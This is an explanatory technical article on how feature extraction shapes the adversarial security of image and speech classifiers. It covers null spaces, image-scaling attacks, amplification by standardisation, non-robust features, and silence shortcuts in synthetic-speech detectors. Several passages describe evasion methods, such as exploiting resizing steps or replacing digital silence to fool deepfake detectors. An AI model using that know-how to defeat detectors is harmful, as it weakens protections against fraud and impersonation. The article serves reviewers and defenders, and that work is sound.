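# How feature extraction affects the security of a classifier: original features, derived features and what attackers can exploit

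## Original and derived features, and what a pipeline discards or amplifies

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "bus", match a recording to one of a few hundred speakers, or label a file "malicious" or "harmless". Nearly all classifiers rely on an earlier step, feature extraction, which turns the input into a fixed-length list of numbers, usually much shorter than the input. The classifier computes its answer from those numbers alone. Engineers mostly choose a feature extraction method for accuracy, speed and memory use, but the choice also affects security because it determines which changes to an input reach the classifier and how large they are when they do.

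The *original features* of a 1024 by 1024 pixel photograph are the brightness values of its pixels as they enter the system. Most image classifiers accept only one size of picture, so the system first shrinks the photograph to, say, 224 by 224. The pixels of the smaller picture are *derived features*, because the system computes them from the original ones before classification. Shrinking reduces the number of values in each colour channel from 1,048,576 to 50,176.

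One second of speech at a common sampling rate is 16,000 numbers, each recording the air pressure at one instant. A standard method cuts the second into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and uses 13 numbers per frame, called cepstral coefficients, to describe how the frame's energy is divided among low and high frequencies. The 16,000 samples are the original features, and the 1,274 coefficients from the resulting 98 frames are the derived features.

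If x is the original input, t the feature extractor and f the classifier, the complete pipeline is f(t(x)). *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) uses this notation for image classifiers and counts cropping, resizing, rounding to fewer brightness levels and JPEG compression all as t. This broad definition is useful because steps that aren't usually called feature extraction can discard just as much information as those that are.

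The boundary between t and f is partly a convention. A neural network computes further features in its inner layers, and *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) includes these latent features in its definition of a feature mapping. For a security review, it is practical to draw the line just before the trained classifier, because t is usually separate code that someone chose or that came as a library's default.

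### Attacks, and the size of a change

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides attacks on classifiers by the stage at which they happen. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with the training examples, their labels or the model's parameters. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. Most research on features and security is about evasion, but a weak feature extractor can also help a poisoning attack. For example, a training picture may look correct to the person who labels it but turn into a different picture when the system resizes it.

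Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, architecture, settings and, for a pipeline, the code of t. NIST includes adaptive attacks in this category, which are designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Few real attackers know this much, but a white-box test shows the worst case. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only a label.

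Grey-box attacks fall between these, and they commonly assume that the attacker knows the feature representation. NIST calls this important wherever feature extraction precedes training, as in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. A reviewer should probably assume at least this much attacker knowledge, because extraction code often comes from public libraries. Attackers may also be able to identify preprocessing by querying the model. Sitawarin and colleagues needed about 50 queries on average to identify a typical resizing step in image models on a public hosting service.

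A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to an input, and a norm measures its size. Two norms are common in this field. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Two perturbations can be similar in size under one norm and very different under the other. For example, ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale picture by one step, nobody will notice; the ℓ2 size is 224/255, or 0.88, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.004. If the attacker instead turns a single black pixel white, the ℓ2 size is nearly the same, at 1, but the ℓ∞ size rises from 0.004 to 1.

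The ℓ2 size of a change also depends on the size of the picture. The same one-step change to every pixel of a 1024 by 1024 picture has an ℓ2 size of 4.0, so an ℓ2 distance quoted for one resolution means little at another.

Both norms are proxies for whether a person would still give the input its old label, which is harder to measure. They are tolerable proxies for images and sound when the changes are small, but they hardly work for software. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that some features of a program can only increase (an attacker can add calls to system functions but not safely remove them), and that whether the altered program still runs matters more than a cap on the total feature change.

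### Before capture, on the stored input, on the features

*FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018), a study of noise filters in front of a traffic-sign classifier, separates three places where an attacker can act. The distinction applies to any pipeline.

The attacker may act before capture, by changing the scene in front of a camera or the sound reaching a microphone. The sensor is then part of the feature extractor, because it also alters the input. A camera, for example, blurs the image, adds noise and shifts colours. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues (2016) photographed printed adversarial images with a phone and fed the photos to Inception v3, an image classifier, which still misclassified a significant fraction of them.

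Two reviews describe this experiment differently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) stresses that the photographers were free to vary angle and lighting. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the prints seem to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera with small changes in distance and light. Both can be right, since uncontrolled conditions may not vary much. Later attackers designed their attacks to handle such variation. NIST lists printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs.

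More often the attacker acts on the stored input, such as a picture uploaded to a content filter, an app submitted to a store or an email attachment. The attacker can set every original feature exactly, to the precision of the file format, before t runs. The attacker needs no special access and little mathematics. NIST describes a commercial phishing page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation.

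The third possibility is to change the derived features directly, after t has run. Khalid and colleagues observe that this would require access to the hardware, which is difficult to get in practice, and that most published attacks on classifiers nevertheless assume such access. Researchers make this assumption for convenience, because starting from the features lets them search for a small change d such that f(t(x) + d) is wrong, without dealing with t.

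Such a search can return features that no real input has. In the speech example, the frames overlap so much that every sample in one frame also belongs to a neighbouring frame. To alter the 13 coefficients of a single frame, an attacker has to alter samples that also belong to the next or previous frame, so a table in which only one row has changed may not correspond to any recording. A change in derived features is *realisable* if some valid, working original input produces it.

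Pierazzi and colleagues explain when an attacker can work back from features to inputs. If the feature extraction function t is differentiable, the attacker can pass gradients back through it to find how to adjust the original features, even when t has no inverse. If t is neither differentiable nor invertible, as with most features taken from software, the attacker has to try transformations of the actual object and observe how the features change. A test on the features alone can therefore exaggerate the danger by counting changes that are not realisable. It can also understate the danger if t turns a tiny change in the input into a larger change in the features than the tester tried.

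### What a linear extractor discards

Suppose each derived feature is a weighted sum of original features, so that t(x) = Mx for a matrix M with one row per derived feature. Cropping and resizing have this form, and so does projection onto principal components, apart from a constant shift. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, the features become

M(x + δ) = Mx + Mδ,

so the change at the classifier's input is Mδ, whatever x was.

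The *null space* of M is the set of all δ for which Mδ = 0, so adding any such δ to the input leaves the derived features unchanged. Cropping is the simplest example. Cutting a 256 by 256 picture down to its central 224 by 224 pixels discards 15,360 of 65,536 pixels, or 23%, and an attacker can change that border in any way without affecting the classifier's output. Resizing also allows changes inside the picture that have no effect on the output. A matrix that reduces 1,048,576 pixels to 50,176 has a null space of at least 998,400 dimensions.

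Two clearly different inputs form a *collision* when they have the same features, or nearly the same. Collisions deserve attention early in a design because no later stage can repair them. If a feature extractor t gives t(x₁) = t(x₂), then f(t(x₁)) = f(t(x₂)) for every classifier f, so more training data, a larger network or a mathematical proof of the classifier's robustness will not separate the two inputs.

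An extractor doesn't need to avoid all collisions. Any extractor that shortens the input by a linear rule has them, and most are desirable. For example, a road sign classifier gains nothing from distinguishing two photographs that differ only in sensor noise. A reviewer needs to know whether the null space contains changes that a person would care about.

### What the remaining changes cost

An attacker who wants to move the features by some amount d needs a δ with Mδ = d. There are usually many, and the cheapest follows from a short argument. Any such δ splits into two perpendicular parts, one in the null space of M and one in the span of M's rows. The null-space part adds length and contributes nothing to the features, so the shortest δ has none of it. What remains has the form Mᵀλ for some vector λ. Putting that into Mδ = d gives MMᵀλ = d, and hence

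δ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹d = M⁺d,

where M⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse* of M. (The middle expression needs the rows of M to be independent. If they are not, some values of d are out of reach for every input, and M⁺d only gets as close as possible.) Sitawarin and colleagues use this formula to carry a change in a small picture back to the large original, a problem that earlier work had solved by gradient search. In practice pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which can push the price up.

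Suppose a greyscale picture is reduced fourfold per side, so that each block of 4 by 4 original pixels yields one output pixel, and an attacker wants to shift that output pixel by d. If the reduction keeps one of the 16 pixels and drops the others, the row of M has one entry of 1 and fifteen zeros, and the smallest perturbation changes the kept pixel by d. If the reduction averages the 16 pixels, every entry of the row is 1/16, MMᵀ is 16 × (1/16)² = 1/16, and its inverse is 16. M⁺d is then a change of d in all 16 pixels, which has an ℓ2 size of √(16d²) = 4d.

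| Reduction | Cheapest change to the block | ℓ2 cost | ℓ∞ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one pixel in 16 | d in the kept pixel | d | d |
| Average the 16 pixels | d in every pixel | 4d | d |

The ℓ∞ size of the change cannot fall below d in the second row, because an average of 16 changes is never larger than the largest of them. So averaging quadruples the ℓ2 size of the change an attacker needs but leaves the ℓ∞ size the same, so it doesn't hinder an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. A claim that one resizing method is "more robust" than another is incomplete without the norm used to measure the attack.

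Keeping one pixel from each block of 16 and averaging the block both discard 15 of every 16 dimensions, but they give an attacker different options. When one pixel is kept, the other fifteen can take any values without affecting the output. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels controls the whole output picture while leaving 94% of the original pixels unchanged, which is the principle of image-scaling attacks. When the block is averaged, changes within it leave the output unaffected only if they add up to zero, so an attacker can hide fine texture there but cannot lighten or darken the whole block unnoticed.

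Measurements by Sitawarin and colleagues fit this arithmetic closely. They attacked ResNet-18, a standard network for classifying photographs, and recorded the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations that fooled it. With 224 by 224 pictures and no resizing, the average for their strongest attack was 3.6. When pictures were reduced from 1024 to 224 pixels per side by keeping single pixels, an attack that took the resizing into account averaged 3.7. Bilinear resizing instead makes each output pixel a weighted average of four original ones. Shifting an output pixel by d then takes a perturbation of size d divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This size lies between d and 2d, depending on where the output pixel falls among its four neighbours. Averaged over the positions that occur in this reduction, it is about 1.6 times d, which predicts a distance of 5.7. The measured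 distance was 6.0.

Bicubic resizing scored 4.5, making it easier to attack than bilinear resizing, even though it draws on 16 original pixels instead of four. The difficulty depends on how evenly the weights are spread, not on how many there are, and bicubic resizing puts most of its weight on the nearest pixels.

An attack on the pixel-keeping pipeline did worse when it ignored the resizing step, t. It ended at 16.5, almost exactly 3.6 times 1024/224, as expected when a change is spread evenly over a million pixels but only one in 21 affects the result.

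### Amplification

The same matrix can also cause *amplification*, where a small change to the input becomes a large change in the derived features. This can happen when a system standardises its features before training, as many do. Standardising subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all features vary on a similar scale. The subtraction shifts every input equally, so only the division affects the size of a change. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, the corresponding entry of M is 100, and a change of 0.01 becomes a change of 1, as large as the typical variation of any other standardised feature. If the standard deviation is 10, the same change becomes 0.001.

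Features with tiny standard deviations are often nearly constant in the training data, such as a corner pixel that is black in almost every picture. An attacker who brightens that pixel by an amount no person would notice can push its standardised value far outside its range in the training set.

Whether this changes the label depends on f. A linear classifier that gives the standardised feature a weight of w behaves just like one that gives the raw feature a weight of 100w, so training on raw values could in principle have led to the same weakness. In practice it often would not have, because common training methods penalise large weights, and the penalty for 100w is much greater than for w. Standardisation removes this restraint on the classifier, which may have been useful for features that barely vary.

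Standardisation also distorts tests. Suppose a tester allows perturbations of up to 0.1 in every standardised feature. This permits a change of 0.001 in the original value of the first feature above and a change of 1 in that of the second. If a real attacker can change any original value by 0.01, the test allows only a tenth of that change on the first feature but a hundred times that change on the second. Testers should state perturbation sizes for the original features, because those are what attackers usually change.

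When feature extraction multiplies the input by a matrix, the matrix's *singular values* determine both amplification and collisions. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks different directions of the input space. In a direction with singular value σ, an attacker must change the input by 1/σ in ℓ2 norm to change the features by one unit. When σ is large, a small input change therefore produces a large feature change, which is amplification. When σ is close to zero, inputs that differ greatly in that direction have nearly the same features, and when σ is zero they collide exactly.

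### Extractors that are not linear

Cepstral coefficients involve a logarithm, and JPEG compression involves rounding, so neither fits the form Mx. For a smooth extractor the *Jacobian* takes the place of M. This is the matrix J whose entry in row i and column j says how fast derived feature i changes as original feature j changes, at the particular input x. For small perturbations,

t(x + δ) ≈ t(x) + Jδ,

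and the whole analysis carries over: the null space of J holds the directions in which the features stand still to a first approximation, and J⁺d is approximately the cheapest way to produce a feature change d. The Jacobian also serves the attacker directly. By the chain rule, multiplying the gradient at the derived features by Jᵀ gives the gradient at the original ones, which is how Sitawarin and colleagues steer attacks through compression, using a smooth approximation of it.

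Unlike M, the Jacobian depends on the input. For example, if a feature is the natural logarithm of the energy E in one frequency band, its derivative is 1/E. In a loud passage with E = 1, an extra 0.001 of energy moves the feature by about 0.001. In a near-silent passage with E = 0.001, the same addition doubles the energy and moves the feature by about 0.69. A reviewer who computes the Jacobian only for typical, well-recorded speech would miss this amplification.

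The approximation is also local, so a search based on the Jacobian can miss collisions between inputs that are far apart. For example, flipping the sign of every sample in a recording leaves the energy at each frequency unchanged, yet the flipped recording is twice as far from the original in ℓ2 distance as silence is. This particular collision is harmless because a listener hears practically no difference.

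The method fails when the extractor rounds values. If a system rounds brightness to 16 levels, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, which is right for changes within a level but misses those that cross a boundary between levels. A change of 0.001 that crosses a boundary moves the derived value by 1/15, or 0.067. The same extractor therefore produces collisions for most small changes and amplifies a few, in this case 67-fold. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the combined effect on ResNet-18. An attack that allowed for rounding to 16 levels needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.1 to fool the classifier, slightly less than the 3.6 needed without rounding.

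### Too much invariance, too much sensitivity

An extractor or classifier is *invariant* to a change in its input if its output stays the same, and *sensitive* to it if the output changes. Whether either is a fault depends on what the input means. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) establish that meaning with an oracle, which is a person or some other source of the true label. In the familiar kind of adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes although the true label does not, because the system was too sensitive to something irrelevant. In an invariance-based example, the true label changes but the classifier's answer, or the features in some layer of it, stay the same.

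To find out how far excessive invariance goes, researchers built a neural network that can run backwards. For each photograph, it produces 1,000 scores, one per class, which alone determine the label, along with a large remainder. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

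The network misclassified 29.5% of a standard test set, close to the 30.4% for ResNet-18. A gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in ResNet-152, a conventional network that is not invertible.

A function that turns some 150,000 pixel values into 1,000 scores is bound to have collisions, and finding these particular ones took full knowledge of the network. They are still worrying because they include near-natural pictures of other things. A simpler experiment in the same work suggests that a shortage of data is not the explanation. The researchers trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a correct label but not the use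 of every relevant cue.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) shows that failures of sensitivity and invariance trade off against each other, so fixing sensitivity first can make invariance worse. The usual defence makes the classifier's answer constant within some distance ε of each training example. If another input within that distance has a different true label, a constant answer must be wrong for one of the two. For example, the surfaces of the spheres of radius 1 and 10 lie 9 apart, so a classifier that labels the inner sphere correctly and keeps its answer constant within a distance of 10 of every point on it must misclassify points on the outer sphere.

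A mathematical proof of robustness establishes that no perturbation up to a stated size, ε, will change a classifier's correct answer. If a perturbation within that limit changes the input's true label, the classifier is guaranteed to keep its old answer and be wrong. Whoever sets ε therefore needs some idea of how close together inputs with different true labels can be.

A classifier can partly compensate for an oversensitive extractor by giving the amplified features little weight, but it cannot repair a collision, where the extractor gives different inputs the same features. The extractor therefore has to discard the right information, and which information that is depends on the task. Recordings of the same sentence by two different people should more or less collide in a system that transcribes speech, but in a system that checks who is speaking before it opens a bank account, the same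 collision lets an impostor in.

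## Finding out which features a classifier depends on

Feature extraction affects a classifier even when it discards no information. Different sets of weights can often fit the same training data about equally well while relying on different features, and the scale of the features influences which set training produces. Accuracy on ordinary data doesn't show which features the classifier depends on, so a reviewer has to find out by experiment.

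### Rescaling changes what a classifier learns

A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx + b and answers with its sign. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

½wᵀw + Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b)),

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, either +1 or −1, and ℓ is a loss that is large when the score has the wrong sign. The term ½wᵀw is the penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, so a feature gets weight only if that reduces the loss by enough.

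Suppose an engineer trains the same kind of classifier on Bx instead of x, where B is an invertible matrix. Training now looks for weights u that minimise

½uᵀu + Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ(uᵀBxᵢ + b)).

The score uᵀBx equals wᵀx when w = Bᵀu, so the complete pipeline is still a linear classifier on the original features. Because B is invertible, every w remains available, with u = (Bᵀ)⁻¹w. Only the penalty changes:

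uᵀu = wᵀB⁻¹(Bᵀ)⁻¹w = wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

Training on Bx is therefore the same as training on x with the penalty ½wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w. This result comes from *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017), which has BBᵀ where this derivation has BᵀB. The two are equal when B is diagonal, as in the next example, but not in general.

Let B = diag(1, 0.1), which shrinks the second of two features to a tenth. The penalty becomes ½(w₁² + 100w₂²), so weight on the second feature is penalized 100 times as much. Suppose the two features are exact copies of each other and fitting the data requires weights that add up to 1. Without B, the penalty is smallest when both weights are 0.5, but with B it is smallest when the first is 0.99 and the second is 0.01. Both classifiers give every ordinary input the same score. But an attacker who can change only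 the second feature, by 1, shifts the score by 0.5 without B and by 0.01 with it. An attacker who can change only the first feature benefits from the rescaling, so an engineer using this effect has to know which features are easy to change.

Whitening, a common preprocessing step, does to principal components what standardisation does to single features. It multiplies a component with variance λ by 1/√λ, which multiplies the regularisation penalty on a squared weight for the original component by λ. Like standardisation, it therefore puts little penalty on weights for components that barely vary. Bhagoji and colleagues also propose the opposite, anti-whitening, which multiplies each component by a positive power of its variance. This penalises weights on low-variance components more heavily. Dropping a component is the extreme case, equivalent to an infinite penalty.

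Low-variance components can be a weakness even without whitening. A component with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1 to have the same influence on the score. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found large weights on many of the components with very low variance. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fools a linear classifier points along the weight vector w, so it changes those heavily weighted components most. In their tests, attacks needed larger perturbations after the low-variance components were dropped, and accuracy fell modestly.

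The penalty formula is exact only for linear classifiers, but gradient descent has a similar effect on the first layer of a neural network, even without a penalty. If g is the gradient with respect to w, a step of size η changes u by −ηBg, and so changes w = Bᵀu by −ηBᵀBg. With B = diag(1, 0.1), the weight on the second feature moves 100 times more slowly. Training stops after a limited number of steps, so features whose weights move slowly often contribute less. How much less is hard to predict, because training a neural network can lead to many different solutions.

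### Predictive cues that a small change reverses

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, and f scaled to have an average of zero, the feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to each input, that is, if

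E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this condition is a *non-robust feature*.

A feature can be highly predictive and easy to reverse. Suppose, as an artificial example, that pictures of dogs contain a faint checkerboard that raises half the pixels by 0.002 and lowers the other half by the same amount, while pictures of cats contain the reverse. Each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so nobody can see the pattern. Averaging over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture reduces the noise to 0.2/224, or about 0.0009, so a rule that labels pictures by the sign of the pattern is right about 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by one brightness step (0.0039) against the pattern reverses it, and the rule is then wrong about 98% of the time.

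Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real image classifiers use such features, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a target class, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier predict that class, and relabelled the perturbed picture as that class. A dog relabelled "cat" still looks like a dog. They then trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

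In one version, each picture's target label was random, so it was almost unrelated to the picture's visible content. In the other, all pictures of a given class had the same target label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A classifier that learned what dogs look like from this set would label every real dog a cat, and its test accuracy would fall below the 10% expected from guessing.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
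|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifiers had evidently learned a good deal about real photographs from the perturbations alone. This may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If separately trained models learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool all of them. Consistent with this, the architectures that learned most from the set with fixed targets were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

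### What the replies changed

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a published comment on the experiment, suggests that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten linear features that provably withstand small perturbations. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random targets, well above guessing, but only 6.81% with the fixed ones. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet column. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%.) Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point and replied that they had built the set with fixed targets for this reason. The 43.7% from the fixed targets is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% from the random ones, although people also quote the 63.3%.

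Another reply, by Preetum Nakkiran, concerns adversarial examples that work differently. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated his experiment, using perturbations computed to fool one network without changing the answers of copies trained from other random starting points. Classifiers trained on the perturbed pictures learned almost nothing about normal ones. They scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% in the researchers' own repetition of the original experiment.

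Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. They estimated how common bugs are by measuring how much each perturbation changed the average output of four other copies of the network. About 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network barely changed that average when pixels could change by up to 3/255, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8/255. The measure assumes that the copies learn much the same features, which may not hold for every architecture, but the drop is steep enough to suggest that an attacker who can make reasonably large changes mostly exploits features of the data rather than bugs. Retraining may remove a bug, but the network will probably learn the same non-robust features again.

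Removing non-robust features from the training data doesn't reliably stop a classifier from depending on them either. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set restricted to the features of an adversarially trained network (one trained on perturbed inputs), and reported that ordinary training on it produced considerable robustness. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, the resulting classifier was right on 42.2% of test images under attacks of up to 3/255, but on only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the new network again depended on non-robust features.

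A separate objection is that features which look like noise to people can't really be about cats and dogs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried such features in self-supervised learning, where a network first learns from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden parts. On CIFAR-10, the worst result over four training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, measured as a fraction of the accuracy achieved with complete pictures. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This matters little for an ordinary supervised classifier, which uses them anyway. It may matter for attacks that transfer from one network to another, because adversarial examples made using networks trained by one method rarely worked against networks trained by another.

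Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones from those that are artefacts of the dataset. If that is right, an extractor can filter out the artefacts with little loss, but not the entangled features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, which is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

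*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain useful nonrobust features. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), such features can mislead a standard classifier even on unaltered photographs.

### Silence as a shortcut

Non-robust features are by definition vulnerable to small perturbations, but a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task, need not be. A well-documented example comes from ASVspoof 2019, a public benchmark for detectors that separate recordings of people from synthetic speech. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the benchmark's genuine recordings tend to begin and end with much longer silences than the fakes. This is probably because engineers usually strip silence from the recordings they train speech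 synthesisers on, so the synthesisers don't produce any.

Tests based on small perturbations would miss this shortcut. Inserting half a second of silence before a sentence shifts every later sample, so the new recording is about as far from the old one in ℓ2 distance as an unrelated sentence would be, even though a listener hears the same words in the same voice. A detector could be provably robust to small changes and still fail on the new recording.

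### Training on the suspected cue alone

The most direct check is to train a classifier on the suspected cue alone. Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network on a single number per recording, the length of the leading silence in seconds. They reported an *equal error rate* of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected.

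A result that far below 50%, from a cue that has no necessary connection with speech synthesis, means that the benchmark can't distinguish a good detector from a system that only measures duration. The reviewer should therefore distrust every score on that data, including scores from systems that nobody has examined yet.

This test measures how well the cue predicts the label, not whether the full classifier uses it. Müller and colleagues found indirect evidence that their larger models did use the silence length. Supplying it as an extra input did not improve them, presumably because they already extracted it from the audio. The test can also be falsely reassuring. The same single-number network had an error of 31.1% on the benchmark's development data, which contains other synthesis methods, so someone who stopped there would have underestimated the problem by half. A cue may also be useless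 alone but informative in combination with others, for example if silence only matters relative to the length of the sentence.

### Removing a group of features

The complementary test removes the cue and leaves everything else unchanged. A large drop in accuracy is a bad result if the cue should be irrelevant or if an attacker can change it freely. Müller and colleagues trained and tested three detectors on audio with the silence at both ends left in, and again with it trimmed.

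| Detector | Equal error rate, silence kept | Equal error rate, silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.87% | 27.23% |
| CNN | 7.48% | 26.27% |
| LSTM | 8.33% | 27.28% |

Without silence, these networks did worse than the network given only the length of the silence. They used a spectrogram-like representation, but RawNet2, which takes audio samples directly, was also affected. Its error rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when silence was removed from its training audio. Both representations preserve the length of a pause, so a classifier can learn it from either.

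The result depends on whether the reviewer retrains the classifier after removing the feature. In a further experiment, Müller and colleagues trained the LSTM on complete recordings and trimmed only the test audio, and its error rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. That is about 8 points worse than the LSTM trained on trimmed audio, and this difference is roughly the effect of testing on inputs unlike the training data. The other 19 points or so of the increase come from losing information that the network could not replace even when it was trained without it.

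Newer extractors still have this problem. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech. Trimming silence from only the test audio raised the equal error rate at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. On a separate set of public figures' recordings, training on trimmed audio lowered the error at three layers even when the test audio kept its silence. At others it helped only if the test audio was trimmed too, so removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the classifier learns something better.

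Removal tests can overstate or understate how much a classifier depends on a feature. They understate it when features are redundant. In the earlier example, two identical features each have a weight of 0.5. If the features average zero and there is no offset, deleting one halves every score but changes no sign, so accuracy stays the same even though the classifier depended on that feature for half its score. Correlated features should therefore be removed together.

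Tests that remove a feature by editing the recording give too poor a result when the edit also damages something else. One way to neutralise part of a recording is to overwrite or pad it with zeros. Elabid and Arar show that padding also changes WavLM's features for the speech, because an early layer normalises its values over the whole input. The average relative change was 0.31 on complete recordings and 0.44 on trimmed ones. Trimming with a strict threshold for silence may also cut quiet speech, such as a soft consonant at the end of a word.

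### Filtering frequency bands

A reviewer who has no particular cue in mind can remove one range of frequencies at a time and see when accuracy drops. In pictures, low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine texture. In sound, they correspond to low and high pitch. It is worrying if accuracy collapses after the reviewer removes a band that people hardly need for the task, or if it stays high when only such a band is left.

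*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) applies this test, among others, to a detector of synthetic speech and explains why it is hard to interpret. Synthesis leaves traces in the speech itself, and a good detector should use them. If a filter removes the band that contains those traces, accuracy falls even though the detector was working properly. Edits to the silent parts don't affect the traces, so a drop in accuracy after such edits is much better evidence of a shortcut. Rubio and colleagues also require that the cue be correlated with the label in the training data. Otherwise the drop may only reflect a change in recording conditions, which lowers the accuracy of almost any model.

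Their results are given as detection cost, a weighted combination of missed fakes and false alarms. In one configuration, the detection cost was 0.004 on unaltered audio, and adding silence or noise to either end multiplied it by between 44 and 67. In another, it started at 0.109, and the same edits multiplied it by at most 2.4. These factors mainly reflect the different starting points rather than a huge difference in reliance on silence, because one of the edits brought the detection cost to about 0.26 in both configurations. Reviewers should ask for absolute error rates as well as relative ones.

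In the configuration that started at 0.109, Rubio and colleagues found that applying one of the filters to the fakes alone cut the cost by a third, but applying it to the genuine recordings too raised the cost to 17 times its original value. All of that rise must come from genuine recordings that the detector rejected after filtering. The detector may have treated unfamiliar sound as fake, in which case the experiment is weak evidence of what the missing band contributed. Running the test separately on each class exposes this problem, as does retraining the classifier on filtered data. If accuracy recovers after retraining, the classifier didn't need the band.

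The size of the edit is also worth checking. Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to recordings, but the detector takes only about four seconds of audio. If the code adds silence to the start of a recording before cutting it to length, the detector receives almost no speech.

### When attackers remove the cues

An attacker doesn't need any of this analysis to benefit from a shortcut. The review *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues defeated a detector in 2022 with two simple edits to finished synthetic speech. They added noise to the whole signal and replaced stretches of digital silence, where every sample is exactly zero, with the recorded sound of a quiet room. The second edit is more informative for a reviewer because it left the speech and all its traces of synthesis intact, so the detector had evidently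 not been relying on those traces. Noise can also mask the traces, so a detector that fails under noise may not have been using a shortcut.

The obvious remedy is for the feature extractor to trim the silence at the start and end of each recording, so that recordings which differ only in that silence produce the same features. According to the review, this approach produced a detector that was robust to changes in silence and among the best on the 2019 benchmark. The drawback is that trimming also removes legitimate evidence, such as the faint background noise of a real room, which may be hard for synthesisers to imitate. Adding more training data is less dependable. Rubio and colleagues found that including the training set of a newer benchmark, ASVspoof 5, strengthened the link between silence and label, because that set has the same imbalance.

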